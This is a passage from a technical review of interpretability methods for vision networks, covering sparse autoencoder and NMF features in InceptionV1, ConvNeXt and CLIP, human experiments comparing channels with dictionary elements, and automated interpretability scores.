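If f/95 is generic, it should fire on fur boundaries along with the specific feature. But absorption can occur in this kind of pair, which would leave f/95 inactive on fur. Gorton's examples would look the same either way, because they come only from places where f/95 is active.

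### How features spread across branches

The two boundary features come from an SAE trained only on the 5×5 branch of mixed3b. In Gorton's SAE on the whole layer, many features span several branches, and reliance on the 5×5 branch varies widely. The feature that relied on it most had about 80% of its positive weight there, while some had almost none. Curve detectors were among the most reliant, as the location of the curve channels would suggest.

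An SAE trained on only one branch can miss a feature that has little weight in that branch. If just 5% of the length of the feature's direction lies in the branch, the SAE receives the feature at a twentieth of its full strength. The L1 penalty removes weak features, so it may remove this one even if it is strong in the full layer.

In preliminary SAEs on later layers, mixed4e looked similar to mixed3b. In mixed5b, a small fraction of features were very concentrated in the 5×5 branch, but most were more distributed. Gorton did not investigate what the concentrated features detect.

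Bozoukov studied branch specialisation in mixed4a to mixed4e, using whole-layer TopK SAEs with 32 active features. An animal feature in mixed4c has about 40% of its norm in the 5×5 branch, and Bozoukov counts it as specialised. In mixed4d, most features for animal parts have between 40% and 60% of their norm in that branch.

These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing what an unspecialised feature would score. A direction with equal entries for all 512 channels of mixed4c would have $\sqrt{64/512} = 35\%$ of its length in the 64 channels of the 5×5 branch, because a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If the measure adds up squared entries instead, the same direction would score 12.5%.

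| Layer | Reported share in the 5×5 branch | Even spread, by length | Even spread, by squared length |
|---|---|---|---|
| mixed3b | about 80% for the most concentrated feature | 45% | 20% |
| mixed4c | about 40% for one animal feature | 35% | 12.5% |
| mixed4d | 40–60% for most animal-part features | 35% | 12% |

Gorton's most concentrated feature is well above both baselines. Bozoukov's mixed4c feature is barely above the first baseline but more than three times the second, so whether it is specialised depends on how Bozoukov computed the share. Differences in activation scale could also affect the shares, because channels with larger activations tend to need larger decoder entries. Dividing each entry by its channel's typical activation would make the branches easier to compare.

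### Poses, colours and dogs in mixed4

Bozoukov's examples suggest that features in the 5×5 branches gradually shift from shapes to kinds of animal in later layers. In mixed4a, the branch's features respond to complex geometric shapes, as Voss, Goh and colleagues had suggested based on its channels. In mixed4b, they respond mainly to animals in particular poses or orientations, including the left- and right-facing ones mentioned earlier. Mixed4c has both pose features and general animal features. Features in mixed4d and mixed4e are more specific to particular kinds of animal, including dog breeds.

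Colour features in mixed4d generally have a large share of their weight in the 1×1 branch. This makes sense because a 1×1 filter can combine colour signals at one position without using neighbouring positions, whereas recognising an animal's pose requires information from a wider area.

Animal features would be common in these layers even if no branch specialised in animals. About 400 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are animals, and around 120 of those are dog breeds, so the network needs many features to tell them apart. Showing that the 5×5 branch specialises in animals would require comparing its proportion of animal features with those of the other branches. Bozoukov provides graphs of how features are distributed but does not classify all the features, and describes the examples as showing a general trend.

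Features are also harder to inspect in these layers. Bozoukov found that feature visualizations in mixed4 tend to be very abstract, and used dataset examples at various activation levels to work out what they depicted. The visualizations and examples agreed more often than not. But someone who has already seen photographs of dogs may find a dog in an ambiguous visualization more easily, which could inflate the agreement. Having one person describe the visualizations and another describe the dataset examples would avoid this bias.

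Examples that activate a feature weakly may also show a neighbouring feature's pattern, which would make the feature look more mixed than it is. Bozoukov ties the encoder to the decoder, so that each feature's encoder vector is the same as its decoder direction, to reduce the number of features that never fire. This prevents the encoder from subtracting overlapping directions, so a feature can respond to a pattern that merely overlaps its own, as in the earlier two-channel example. TopK removes this false response only if at least 32 other features respond more strongly.

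Bozoukov also used UMAP to map the decoder directions for the 5×5 branches of mixed4b and mixed4c. In both maps, animal features appear to form a ring around the rest, which Bozoukov describes as a manifold and takes as a sign that the two layers are related. The rings are weak evidence for this because UMAP can distort the overall shape. Rotating a drawn curve gives a known order in which the points should appear, but there is no such order to check the animal features against.

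### The last layer of InceptionV1

Mixed5b, the last layer before the classifier, is a harder test for a dictionary because its channels seldom match recognisable concepts. According to Bozoukov, Gorton (2024) found interpretable features within the layer's polysemantic channels and a circuit from mixed5a. Gorton called this work a preliminary exploration. It suggests that the method works beyond the simple patterns of early vision, but the examples don't show how many of the layer's features are equally clear.

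Late features allow a check that does not depend on judging pictures. Because InceptionV1's class scores are linear in the channel averages, a feature's contribution to the score for class $k$ in the reconstruction is

$$(v_k \cdot d_i)\,\bar{f}_i,$$

where $v_k$ contains the classifier's weights for that class, $d_i$ is the feature's decoder direction and $\bar{f}_i$ is its average activation over the grid. If a feature seems to detect dog snouts, its product $v_k \cdot d_i$ should generally be higher for dogs than for cars. A mismatch would be a reason to look at the examples again. A match would not prove the label right, since features for fur or floppy ears would also favour dogs.

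### Aircraft parts in ConvNeXt

Sharma both inspected features and experimented on a ConvNeXt-Tiny classifier that sorts aircraft photographs into 70 families with 92.2% accuracy on the test set. Sharma ranked the 8,192 SAE features by average activation on their 50 strongest test patches, inspected the first 100, and picked eight that were easy to interpret and covered a range of aircraft parts. The last column of the table shows the average fall in the classifier's score for the correct family when Sharma set the feature to zero everywhere in the image.

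| Feature | Sharma's description | Commonest family in the top 50 patches | Fall in correct family's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1420 | Flap track fairings (housings under the wing), some fuselage | A330, 36% | 0.012 |
| 1589 | Cockpits of old warplanes, sometimes noses | DHC-1, 78% | 0.081 |
| 2545 | Rear landing gear, some engines | Boeing 737, 100% | 0.073 |
| 2817 | Rear landing gear struts, parts of the fuselage, areas near engines | Dash 8, 100% | 0.151 |
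| 3807 | Windows of business jets | Gulfstream, 90% | 0.038 |
| 3822 | Struts between biplane wings | DH-82, 98% | 0.121 |
| 3892 | Wings and areas near engines | Boeing 747, 100% | 0.237 |
| 6392 | Windows of airliners | Boeing 737, 78% | 0.074 |

Sharma found that none of the eight features was perfectly monosemantic. Some of the descriptions may also be too general. Feature 2545 is described as detecting rear landing gear, but its 50 strongest patches all come from Boeing 737s, although other aircraft have rear landing gear. The description "lower part of a Boeing 737" would fit the evidence at least as well.

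The 50 patches are the top 0.1% of about 49,000 in the test set, so they are the kind of extreme sample that Gorton tried to avoid. They are also less varied than they appear. The test set has 1,000 photographs, about 14 per family on average, so 50 patches from a family of average size must include several from the same photograph.

Sharma's blurring experiment shows that the features point to places that matter to the classifier. Blurring the 3 × 3 block of patches around a feature's strongest position lowered the correct family's score by 4.50 on average, compared with 1.07 for a block in a random place. It changed the classifier's prediction in 22% of cases, compared with 4.5% for random blocks. But blurring also affects any other features that respond to the same block, so the result is better evidence for where the heatmap points than for how the feature is described. Some random blocks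 may also have fallen on sky or runway, where there was less detail to lose.

Zeroing the feature itself is a more direct test, and its effects were much smaller. The correct family's score fell by 0.007 when Sharma removed the feature at its strongest position and by 0.098 at all 49 positions. Neither removal ever changed the prediction. The first drop is small partly because the classifier averages over the grid, which gives each position a weight of only 1/49.

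Sharma compared these results with zeroing a random feature, which had almost no effect. This is a weak control because a randomly chosen feature in a sparse dictionary is usually already inactive, so zeroing it changes nothing. A fairer control would be to remove a different feature that was equally active at the same position.

If the evidence is spread over many features, as Sharma suggests, removing one underestimates the importance of the part it represents. Removing all the landing gear features together would test this. The choice of measurement may also matter. A feature that several families share, such as the one for flap track fairings, can raise the scores of all of them, and removing it might mainly make the classifier worse at ruling out families that lack it.

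### Automatic names for CLIP features

In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) used CLIP to name the features. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together so that a picture and a matching caption get similar vectors. The image encoder in their main experiments is a ResNet-50. They trained an SAE with 8,192 features on its pooled output, a single vector of 1,024 numbers per image, using about three million web images.

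Each decoder direction $d_i$ is in the same space as CLIP's text vectors. The name of a feature is therefore the word whose text vector $T(v)$ points in the most similar direction:

$$\text{name}_i = \arg\max_{v \in V} \cos\big(d_i, T(v)\big),$$

where $V$ contains the 20,000 most frequent English words. InceptionV1 has no text encoder, so its features cannot get names in this way.

The names do not depend on example images, so a feature's top images can be used to check its name. They couldn't if a person had chosen the name by looking at those same images. Rao and colleagues show features named "turquoise", "striped", "sunglasses" and "smiling" whose strongest images fit the names in four datasets not used to train the SAE. The feature "asleep" responds to sleeping animals of different species. However, Rao and colleagues selected these examples from features whose directions closely matched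 their names.

The method always returns a word, even when none fits. One feature got the name "specified", although its images have no clear common theme. Two different features both got the name "bridges". After the researchers added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the vocabulary, each feature got the right name. When they instead removed "bridges", the features got the names "prague" and "lisbon", cities with a well-known arch bridge and suspension bridge, respectively. An odd name can therefore reflect a gap in the vocabulary rather than a feature with no clear theme. CLIP's associations also cause errors, as when a feature named "plane" is active on an airport terminal with no plane in view.

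Rao and colleagues used a classification experiment to test whether the names were accurate enough to be useful. In the training photographs, landbirds always appear on land and waterbirds on water, so a classifier can succeed by relying on the background. The researchers trained a classifier on the SAE features and kept five features for each class. The landbird features were named "sparrow", "parrot", "crow", "forest" and "clic", and the waterbird features "gull", "ducks", "landing", "beach" and "canoeing". The researchers then used the names to decide which features were about birds.

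On a test set that includes birds on the "wrong" background, keeping only the bird features raised accuracy from 82.8% to 89.4% overall and from 57.5% to 71.3% for waterbirds on land. Removing the bird features lowered overall accuracy to 60.8%. The names must therefore be roughly right for most of these ten features. The result does not show that CLIP itself relies on them, because the researchers trained the bird classifier to use the SAE's features.

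Rao and colleagues also ran a survey that avoided some of the problems of hand-picked examples. They ranked the SAE features by how closely each direction matched its name, then drew five at random from each of the top 2,000, the middle 4,192 and the bottom 2,000. They added nine of CLIP's own output channels, chosen in a similar way and named by another automatic method. For each of the 24 units, 22 people looked at twelve strongly activating images and the assigned name, then rated on a five-point scale whether the images shared a recognisable concept and whether the name described it.

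The SAE features scored higher than the channels on both questions. But fifteen features are a small sample of a dictionary of 8,192, and adding raters does not make up for that. Respondents also saw each feature's name while judging its images, which may have helped them notice a common theme, and they saw only strong activations. Features whose directions matched their names poorly were rated low for consistency, and Rao and colleagues concluded that some have no consistent meaning that people can recognise. The bottom group makes up 24% of the dictionary.

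## Human judgements of channels and dictionary elements

Rao and colleagues asked people how clear a feature seemed, which has no right answer. In a stricter kind of experiment, people predict which images a unit responds to, and researchers check their answers against the network. Researchers first ran this experiment on the channels of InceptionV1. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues then used it in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2024) to compare channels with dictionary elements, the directions that NMF learns, in two other convolutional networks.

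### Predicting what a channel responds to

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) designed the task in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. A participant sees two query images in the middle of the screen, one that activates a channel very strongly and one that activates it very little. Nine reference images on the right also activate the channel strongly, and nine on the left activate it least. The participant picks the query that belongs with the images on the right. Guessing gives 50% correct, and participants don't have to describe the pattern in words. A channel's activation for an image is its average over the feature map, so the task does not test whether people know where in the image the channel responds.

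In the first experiment, ten participants who knew convolutional networks completed trials on 45 channels from all nine mixed layers of InceptionV1. They chose correctly in 92% of trials when the references were photographs and in 82% when they were optimized images. Without references, their accuracy was close to chance. A second experiment with 23 people found no significant difference between experts and laypeople, which suggested that later studies could recruit participants online.

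Channels hand-picked for being interpretable scored only slightly higher than randomly chosen ones, and the difference was not significant. One reason may be that a channel can score well on this task without having a single meaning. If a channel responds equally often to five unrelated patterns and participants recognise all of them, nine random references leave out the pattern in the correct query only 13% of the time, so accuracy could still reach 93%. Unrecognisable patterns lower accuracy much more than mixtures of clear ones do. The task may therefore understate how much a dictionary improves on a channel that responds to both cats and cars.

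*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) extended the task to nine networks and 767 units, with more than 1,900 online participants. Participants were around 80% accurate with photographs for all the networks, and none of the newer networks did better than InceptionV1.

They also ran a harder version of the task on units from two ResNets. In the standard version, the query images come from the extreme ends of a unit's range. When the strong query came from the 99th percentile instead, accuracy dropped sharply with photographs as references and fell almost to chance with optimized images. People who can predict a unit's most extreme responses may therefore know little about its ordinary ones. Gorton sampled from ten activation intervals because of the same problem.

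### Matching each channel with an NMF element

Zimmermann and colleagues assumed that features correspond to single units. In a March 2026 version of their study, Colin and colleagues tested whether another set of directions would be easier to understand. They ran two experiments on ResNet50 and one on VGG16, an older network that stacks 3×3 convolutions without branches or residual connections. They evaluated 80 channels per network, from 43 layers of ResNet50 and 11 of VGG16. The ResNet50 channels came from the list Zimmermann and colleagues had used. NMF needs non-negative data, so when a channel came directly from a convolution, Colin and colleagues used its counterpart after normalization and a ReLU instead.

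They then used CRAFT to find one dictionary element to compare with each channel:

1. Find the 300 images in ImageNet's validation set that activate the channel most.
2. Learn a dictionary of ten elements from the activations of the channel's whole layer on those images.
3. Choose the element that is most often the strongest of the ten across the 300 images.
4. Rank 2,900 images by how strongly they activate this element. These are the 2,500 images that activate the original channel most and the 400 that activate it least.

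Each participant saw only channels or only dictionary elements. After nine practice trials, they completed 40 trials, each with a different unit. For a channel, the nine strong reference images were a random sample from its top 150 images, and the nine contrasting images came from its bottom 20.

The study recruited 481 people and collected 16,835 responses, exactly 35 per recruit, so the total probably includes responses from people who failed the attention checks. The results come from the 392 people who passed, about 65 for each kind of unit in each experiment.

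| Experiment | Network | Contrasting images | Elements, % correct | Channels, % correct | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | ResNet50 | Least activating | 83.5 ± 1.4 | 78.8 ± 1.5 | 4.7 |
| II | ResNet50 | Weakly activating, similar categories | 85.1 ± 1.4 | 76.2 ± 1.6 | 8.9 |
| III | VGG16 | Weakly activating, similar categories | 81.5 ± 1.5 | 77.1 ± 1.6 | 4.4 |

The elements scored significantly higher than the channels in all three experiments. If we assume that participants either recognise the pattern or guess at random, an accuracy of $a$ means that they recognise the pattern in a share $2a - 1$ of trials. In Experiment II, this share is 52% for channels and 70% for elements.

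Comparisons between studies are less reliable than comparisons within one. Zimmermann and colleagues measured about 83% for nearly the same ResNet50 channels, compared with 78.8% in Experiment I. Colin and colleagues regard this as a successful replication, but the gap of about 4 points is almost as large as the advantage of elements over channels in Experiment I. The two studies also recruited participants on different platforms and sampled the images differently.

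### The semantic shortcut

Participants can easily solve some trials without understanding the unit. In one example from Experiment I, the contrasting images suggest that the unit does not detect monkeys, so a participant can reject the query that shows a monkey without knowing what the images on the right have in common. Colin and colleagues call this a semantic confound. It affects the earlier studies too, since a channel for fish scales responds most to fish and least to images from unrelated classes.

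In Experiment II, Colin and colleagues made the two sets of references more alike. They took the ImageNet labels of the nine strong references and looked for nine images with the same labels among the 400 that activated the unit least. Four hundred images contain an average of only 0.4 per ImageNet class, so exact matches were often unavailable. When they couldn't find one, they moved up WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings, and accepted a broader category, so a beagle might be matched with another dog. They found matches for 79 of the 80 units and dropped the remaining unit from both conditions.

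With the new contrasting images, accuracy fell by 2.6 points for channels and rose by 1.6 points for elements. The rise is within the margin of error, but the fall is slightly outside it, which suggests that people had relied on the shortcut more for channels. But the new images may also have helped with elements, because if both sets of references show dogs, the difference between them can point directly to the pattern. Colin and colleagues looked through the trials and concluded that the control had only partly removed the shortcut.

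A follow-up study, *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026), measured how much the shortcut raises scores in the original task. The researchers replaced the nine strong references with images from the middle of the unit's activation range, which reveal almost nothing about it. Participants should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. Zimmermann and colleagues had found ResNet50 slightly more interpretable, at 83% against 80%. Subtracting the new baselines reverses the order, leaving ResNet50 with 23 points and the transformer with about 26.

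The baselines were measured for single units in the original task. Dictionary elements could have a different baseline, because each element has its own contrasting images. Repeating the control with elements would show how much of their advantage in Experiment I came from a stronger shortcut. A stronger shortcut is less likely to explain their advantage in Experiment II, because the advantage grew when the contrasting images became more similar to the strong ones.

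### Depth and importance

Participants were more accurate on elements from deeper layers. The correlation between accuracy and relative depth was 0.35 for elements in ResNet50 and 0.38 for those in VGG16, both significant. For channels, the correlation was 0.09 in ResNet50 and 0.24 in VGG16, and neither was significant after correction for multiple tests. Colin and colleagues conclude that the advantage of dictionaries over channels grows with depth.

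The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it looks, because a significant correlation and a non-significant one need not differ significantly from each other. If we treat the elements and channels as independent samples of about 80 each, the two correlations differ by 1.7 standard errors in ResNet50 and 1.0 in VGG16, both below the usual threshold of about 2. A more direct test would correlate depth with the difference in accuracy between each element and its matched channel.

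For channels, both correlations between accuracy and depth are positive. Accuracy should instead fall with depth if channels become more confusing in deeper layers, as the appendix to *Feature Visualization* suggests for mixed5b. Borowski and colleagues also found fairly high accuracy across most of InceptionV1. Late channels often respond to recognisable objects, which may make photographs easy to match even if a channel responds to several kinds of object.

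A dictionary element could be easy to recognise and yet have little effect on what the network does. To check for this, Colin and colleagues estimated each unit's importance with a measure called Gradient×Input,

$$\mathrm{GI}(x, v) = v \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial v},$$

where $v$ is the unit's activation on image $x$ and $f(x)$ is a class score. The derivative says how fast the score changes as the activation changes, so multiplying the two estimates how much the score would fall if the activation dropped to zero. They computed this over the 300 images that activate each unit most.

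In ResNet50, the average difference in importance between an element and its channel was 0.0002, with a standard deviation of 0.0018 across 78 pairs, which is not significant. In VGG16, elements were slightly more important, by 0.002. The elements' clarity therefore did not come from describing features that have no effect on the network's output. However, the estimate assumes that the score changes linearly as a unit is reduced to zero. Removing the units and measuring the change, as Sharma did for aircraft features, would avoid that assumption.

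### Axis alignment and the ranking of two networks

If a layer's features matched its channels, each dictionary element would have one large entry and zeros elsewhere. Colin and colleagues measured how close the elements come to this with a score that Patrik Hoyer had introduced in 2004. For an element $d$ in a layer of $p$ channels,

$$H(d) = \frac{\sqrt{p} - \lVert d\rVert_1 / \lVert d\rVert_2}{\sqrt{p} - 1},$$

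where $\lVert d\rVert_1$ is the sum of the entries and $\lVert d\rVert_2$ is the length of the vector. Take the element (3, 4, 0, 0) in a layer of four channels. Its entries add up to 7 and its length is 5, so the ratio is 1.4 and the score is (2 − 1.4)/(2 − 1) = 0.6. An element that uses one channel, such as (1, 0, 0, 0), scores 1, and one that uses all four equally scores 0.

The average was 0.40 in ResNet50 and 0.45 in VGG16, a highly significant difference. In both networks, elements are far from having one channel each. In a layer with 512 channels, an element spread evenly over 195 of them would score 0.40, and one spread evenly over 166 would score 0.45. Real elements are spread unevenly, so a few channels will matter much more than the rest.

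Colin and colleagues interpret the lower score as a sign that ResNet50 has more superposition. At least two other explanations are possible. CRAFT averages activations over each image crop, so if dogs often appear on grass, one element may combine the channels for both. Such an element would be spread over many channels even if each channel had a single meaning. The score also depends on the layer's width. An element spread evenly over 36% of the channels scores 0.46 in a 64-channel layer but 0.42 in a 512-channel layer. ResNet50 has layers of up to 2,048 channels, whereas VGG16's convolutional layers have at most 512, so width might account for some of the difference.

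ResNet50 was easier to understand than VGG16 when people judged dictionary elements, an advantage that comparing channels alone would miss. With elements, ResNet50 scored 85.1% and VGG16 81.5%. With channels, the two effectively tied, at 76.2% and 77.1%. An earlier automated version of the task, which used only channels, had put VGG16 slightly ahead.

The change in ranking seems real for these particular units. ResNet50 gained 8.9 points from the switch to elements and VGG16 gained 4.4, a difference larger than its margin of error of about 3 points. But the margins reflect variation between participants, not between units. In a pilot study by Zimmermann and colleagues, accuracy varied between units with a standard deviation of 15 points. With that much variation, the difference between two networks' averages over 80 units each has a margin of error of about 4.6 points. ResNet50's lead of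 3.6 points is smaller than that, so another sample of units might not show it. The comparison between elements and channels is more reliable because each element has a matching channel, which cancels part of this variation.

### NMF instead of an SAE

Colin and colleagues give two reasons for using NMF. An SAE can learn directions with negative entries, which no activation vector after a ReLU could match. They also argue that NMF is more stable and avoids the sensitivity of SAEs to training settings.

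The first reason is debatable. Only the sum of the features has to be non-negative, and a negative entry can describe something real, such as a pattern that reduces the activation of a channel that would otherwise be high. An NMF element cannot represent that reduction. As for stability, SAE dictionaries do vary with the random seed, but *CRAFT* notes that an NMF solution is generally not unique either, and that the standard algorithm is only guaranteed to reach a local minimum.

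How Colin and colleagues built the dictionaries probably matters more than their choice of NMF. Each dictionary describes 300 images that strongly activate the same channel. An SAE for a whole layer has to describe every image with a single dictionary, including images unrelated to that channel. It can also have problems with absorption and with blending of features that occur together, and these problems may take a different form with only ten elements and 300 images.

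The element shown to participants was also the most prominent of the ten. Colin and colleagues' choice was reasonable, because a random element might have captured only noise, and choosing by importance would have favoured the dictionary, since they had not chosen the channels by importance. But the scores don't cover the other nine elements. If a channel responds to cats in 60% of its top images and to cars in 40%, the test might show that the cat element is clear without testing the car element.

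The ranking step may have given elements a further advantage. A channel's top 150 images are those that activate it most strongly in the whole validation set of 50,000. An element's top images come from a pool of only 2,900, and the original channel responds to almost all of them. If the element responded more strongly to any of the other 47,100 images, participants would never see them. Ranking all 50,000 images by each element's activation would remove this advantage.

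The improvement may also not depend on finding the network's own features. Sorting a channel's top images into groups that look alike and showing the largest group might raise accuracy as well. Sparsity may not be essential either. In *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, Dey and colleagues (2025) report that principal components are significantly more interpretable than single units in AlexNet, an early convolutional classifier. Principal components are the directions along which activations vary most, and their definition does not favour sparse combinations. Comparing NMF elements, principal components and simple image clusters in the same task would show how much each improves accuracy.

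The results of Colin and colleagues are therefore good evidence that some combination of channels is often easier to understand than a single channel, but only indirect evidence about SAEs. Colin and colleagues leave dictionaries trained on a layer's full activations to future work.

### Other human tests of NMF elements

An earlier experiment in *CRAFT* tested elements without comparing them with channels. Participants saw five image crops, four from one element and one from another, and had to find the odd one out. All five crops came from the same class, so participants could not rely on a difference in class. Machine learning experts were right 70% of the time and laypeople 61%, compared with 20% for guessing.

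Fel and colleagues also tested whether CRAFT's elements help people predict a classifier's decisions. Participants studied example images with the classifier's predictions, then predicted its output on new images. Some also saw the elements, with heatmaps showing where each one was active. The table shows accuracy in the last of three sessions.

| Task | Without explanations | With CRAFT |
|---|---|---|
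| Huskies and wolves, with a biased classifier | 62.9% | 95.5% |
| Leaves that are hard for non-experts to classify | 78.6% | 85.5% |
| Red foxes and kit foxes | 58.8% | 49.4% |

The elements helped a lot when the classifier followed a simple biased rule, and somewhat with leaves. With foxes, where the aim was to understand complicated errors, neither the elements nor any other method in the comparison helped. Recognising each element is not enough to predict how a network will combine them.

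### Human tests of SAE features

Later studies have asked people to judge SAE features, but mostly in transformers. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) write in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that researchers often evaluate SAEs for vision without a user study. They used their own survey to validate an automated score, and they studied only transformers. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) also used human judgements to check an automated score. Three annotators compared the top 16 images of two units and chose the set that looked more focused on one thing.

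*Capability ≠ Interpretability* is the largest of these studies, with about 13,400 usable responses from 377 people. It used TopK SAEs trained on all positions in the final layers of six vision transformers, with ten times as many features as channels. The researchers dropped the task of choosing between two images because it allowed shortcuts. Participants instead saw nine strongly activating photographs with heatmaps and an optimized image. They then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. Another group described features in their own words.

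On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the median score for clicking ranged from 71 for DINOv2, which learned without labels, to 86 for ViT-B, a supervised classifier. People can therefore often tell where an SAE feature will be active. The study did not include channels, so it does not show whether the SAEs made the networks easier to understand. It also used only features that were important for the network's predictions, and these may be clearer than the average feature.

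The study also provides some evidence on stability, which is one reason for choosing NMF. The researchers trained a second SAE for each network with a different random seed, and between 50% and 84% of the original features had a reasonably close match in the second dictionary. Counting only those features changed a network's score by at most 3.3 points and did not always raise it, so unstable features were about as easy to locate as stable ones. Instability is still a reason to doubt that a dictionary contains the network's true features, but it doesn't seem to make individual features harder to understand.

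Participants who described features also rated their confidence. They were most confident about DINOv2, the network with the lowest score for clicking and the least agreement between people's descriptions. This is a reason to be cautious about the survey by Rao and colleagues, which relied on ratings alone.

That small survey still appears to be the closest human comparison of SAE features and channels in a convolutional network. InceptionV1 would suit a larger survey, since Borowski and colleagues have already tested its channels and Gorton and Bozoukov have trained SAEs on many of its layers. Participants in the original task were 92% accurate on the channels, which leaves little room for improvement, so the query images should come from less extreme parts of the activation range. The SAE features should be a random sample from the whole dictionary, with reference images from the whole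 dataset and contrasting images from similar categories.

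## Automated scores and tasks with known answers

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect. Zimmermann and colleagues spent at least $12,000 testing 767 units, and a single dictionary can contain thousands of features. Researchers have compared channels with dictionary features without human raters in two ways. One is to use a second neural network to measure how similar the images that most strongly activate each unit look. The other is to study a network whose task has exact labels, such as a game, and measure how well each unit's activations track those labels. In the two main comparisons of this kind, SAE features scored higher than channels on image similarity but lower on a game.

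### Scoring a direction by its top images

Klindt and colleagues proposed an interpretability index. For a direction $u$, they find the $M = 5$ images that activate it most, $x_1$ to $x_5$, and add up the similarities between them:

$$\mathrm{II}(u) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\mathrm{sim}(x_j, x_k).$$

Dividing by $M$ instead of the number of pairs only rescales the index. The index should be high for five pictures of stripes and low for a mixture of cats and cars.

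Their main similarity measure is LPIPS, which runs both images through a pretrained classifier such as AlexNet and compares the feature maps at several layers. LPIPS is a distance, so the index is negative and values closer to zero are better.

Klindt and colleagues checked LPIPS against people's choices on the two-image task from the human experiments. A program used LPIPS to pick the query image that most resembled any of the nine strongly activating references, and the researchers compared its choices with those of the participants. Agreement was best in the first two of ResNet50's four stages, with an AUC of up to 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was also better in the early layers of InceptionV1. The researchers therefore tested dictionaries only on an early layer.

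An AUC of 0.71 is modest, and it is evidence for a slightly different measure from the index. The program compares query images with nine references, whereas the index compares five images with each other. The human data cover only channels, so they can't show whether the index predicts how people would judge other directions.

### K-means against a sparse autoencoder

The test network was a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. Klindt and colleagues averaged each of layer 1's 256 channels over the feature map, which gave one vector for each of 50,000 training images. They compared the channels with directions found by several methods, including principal components, NMF, an SAE and K-means.

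K-means sorts vectors into $K$ groups and describes each group by its centre. It is an extreme form of sparse coding because each image belongs to exactly one group. The K-means directions had the best average index, −0.0159, and the number of groups (128, 256 or 512) made little difference. The best SAE averaged −0.0188, better than the channels.

Klindt and colleagues trained the SAE, which had an L1 penalty, with several dictionary sizes and penalty strengths. They trained for 200 passes each time and checked that every run had converged. The best average from this search was −0.0188, so a badly chosen penalty probably doesn't explain why the SAE did worse than K-means. A lack of data is a more plausible explanation. The SAE processed 10 million vectors, but only 50,000 were distinct, compared with 13 million for Gorton's mixed3b dictionary. Averaging over positions also makes the vectors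 less sparse, which hurts an SAE but may not hurt K-means.

The index may favour K-means. The main text defines a direction's activation as a dot product, but in an appendix Klindt and colleagues rank images by their distance from a K-means centre. Two images within a distance $r$ of the same centre are at most $2r$ apart, so they have similar values in all 256 channels, whereas two images with the same dot product agree along one direction and can differ in the other 255. If the main comparison also used distances, the ranking method would almost guarantee that the top images for K-means look more alike.

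Even with dot products, the index can score the wrong dictionary higher. Suppose a layer represents ten colours and ten textures independently. An ideal SAE would learn 20 features, and the top images for "red" would have many textures. K-means with 100 groups could learn every combination, such as "red stripes", and the five top images in each group would look nearly identical. The index would score these 100 combinations, which repeat the "red triangle" error, above the 20 features that the layer uses.

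Klindt and colleagues repeated part of the analysis on an untrained network and found that the gap between channels and K-means groups was already present. Average colour best predicted the units' responses in the untrained network, while class labels best predicted them in the trained one. The control did not include SAEs, but it shows that clear-looking directions can come from regularities in the images. A higher index therefore does not by itself show that a method has undone superposition.

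In another experiment, which used no dictionary, they added the standardized activations of two channels and checked whether the sum had a higher index than either channel alone. Most sums scored lower, but a good fraction scored higher. With 256 channels there are 32,640 pairs, so some would improve by luck. Still, the result fits the finding that a combination of channels can be easier for people to understand than a single one.

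### A closer match to human answers

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), built a better substitute for human participants, the Machine Interpretability Score. It uses DreamSim, a newer similarity measure tuned on human judgements, and it compares each query with both sets of references. Let $s(q, E)$ be the average similarity between a query $q$ and a set of references $E$. The probability of a correct answer is

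$$p = \sigma\Big(\alpha\big[s(q^+,E^+) - s(q^+,E^-) - s(q^-,E^+) + s(q^-,E^-)\big]\Big),$$

where plus marks strongly activating images, minus marks weakly activating ones, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The score is the average of $p$ over 20 pairs of queries. Its only fitted parameter is $\alpha$, which they set using 5% of the units with human data.

Across units, the score correlated at 0.80 with human accuracy. About 30 people had judged each unit, so sampling noise would limit even a perfect score to a correlation of about 0.82. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel also tested whether the score could predict accuracy on units that people had not yet judged. In InceptionV1 and a ResNet-50, they selected the 42 untested units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, then recruited 236 new participants. People did best on the high-scoring units and worst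 on the low-scoring ones, with randomly chosen units in between.

This is much stronger validation than an AUC of 0.71, but the score has the same weaknesses as the human task. DreamSim can use the same semantic shortcut that people do, and the score doesn't cover weaker activations.

The definition of a unit includes any combination of channels, so a researcher could score every feature in Gorton's or Bozoukov's dictionaries alongside InceptionV1's own channels. This would give the full distribution of scores for each dictionary instead of hand-picked examples.

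### Known answers in Sokoban

In Sokoban, many things a network might represent have exact labels. The board shows where the targets are, and a recording of the game gives the agent's next move at each step. Taufeeque and colleagues used such labels to compare SAE features with the channels of their recurrent convolutional network, which has three layers of 32 channels each.

Their search covered 60 combinations of SAE settings. An SAE on the last layer with $k = 8$ had features for seven concepts: targets, unsolved boxes and targets, solved targets, and a next move in each of the four directions. For every interpretable feature they found, a single channel already represented the same concept.

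Precision and recall measure how well a unit matches a label. Precision is the share of the unit's active cases in which the concept is present. Recall is the share of the concept's cases in which the unit is active. F1 combines them:

$$P = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad R = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where $TP$ counts correct detections, $FP$ false alarms and $FN$ misses. F1 is closer to the lower of the two values, so a unit cannot get a high F1 by firing all the time or by firing only in the most obvious cases.

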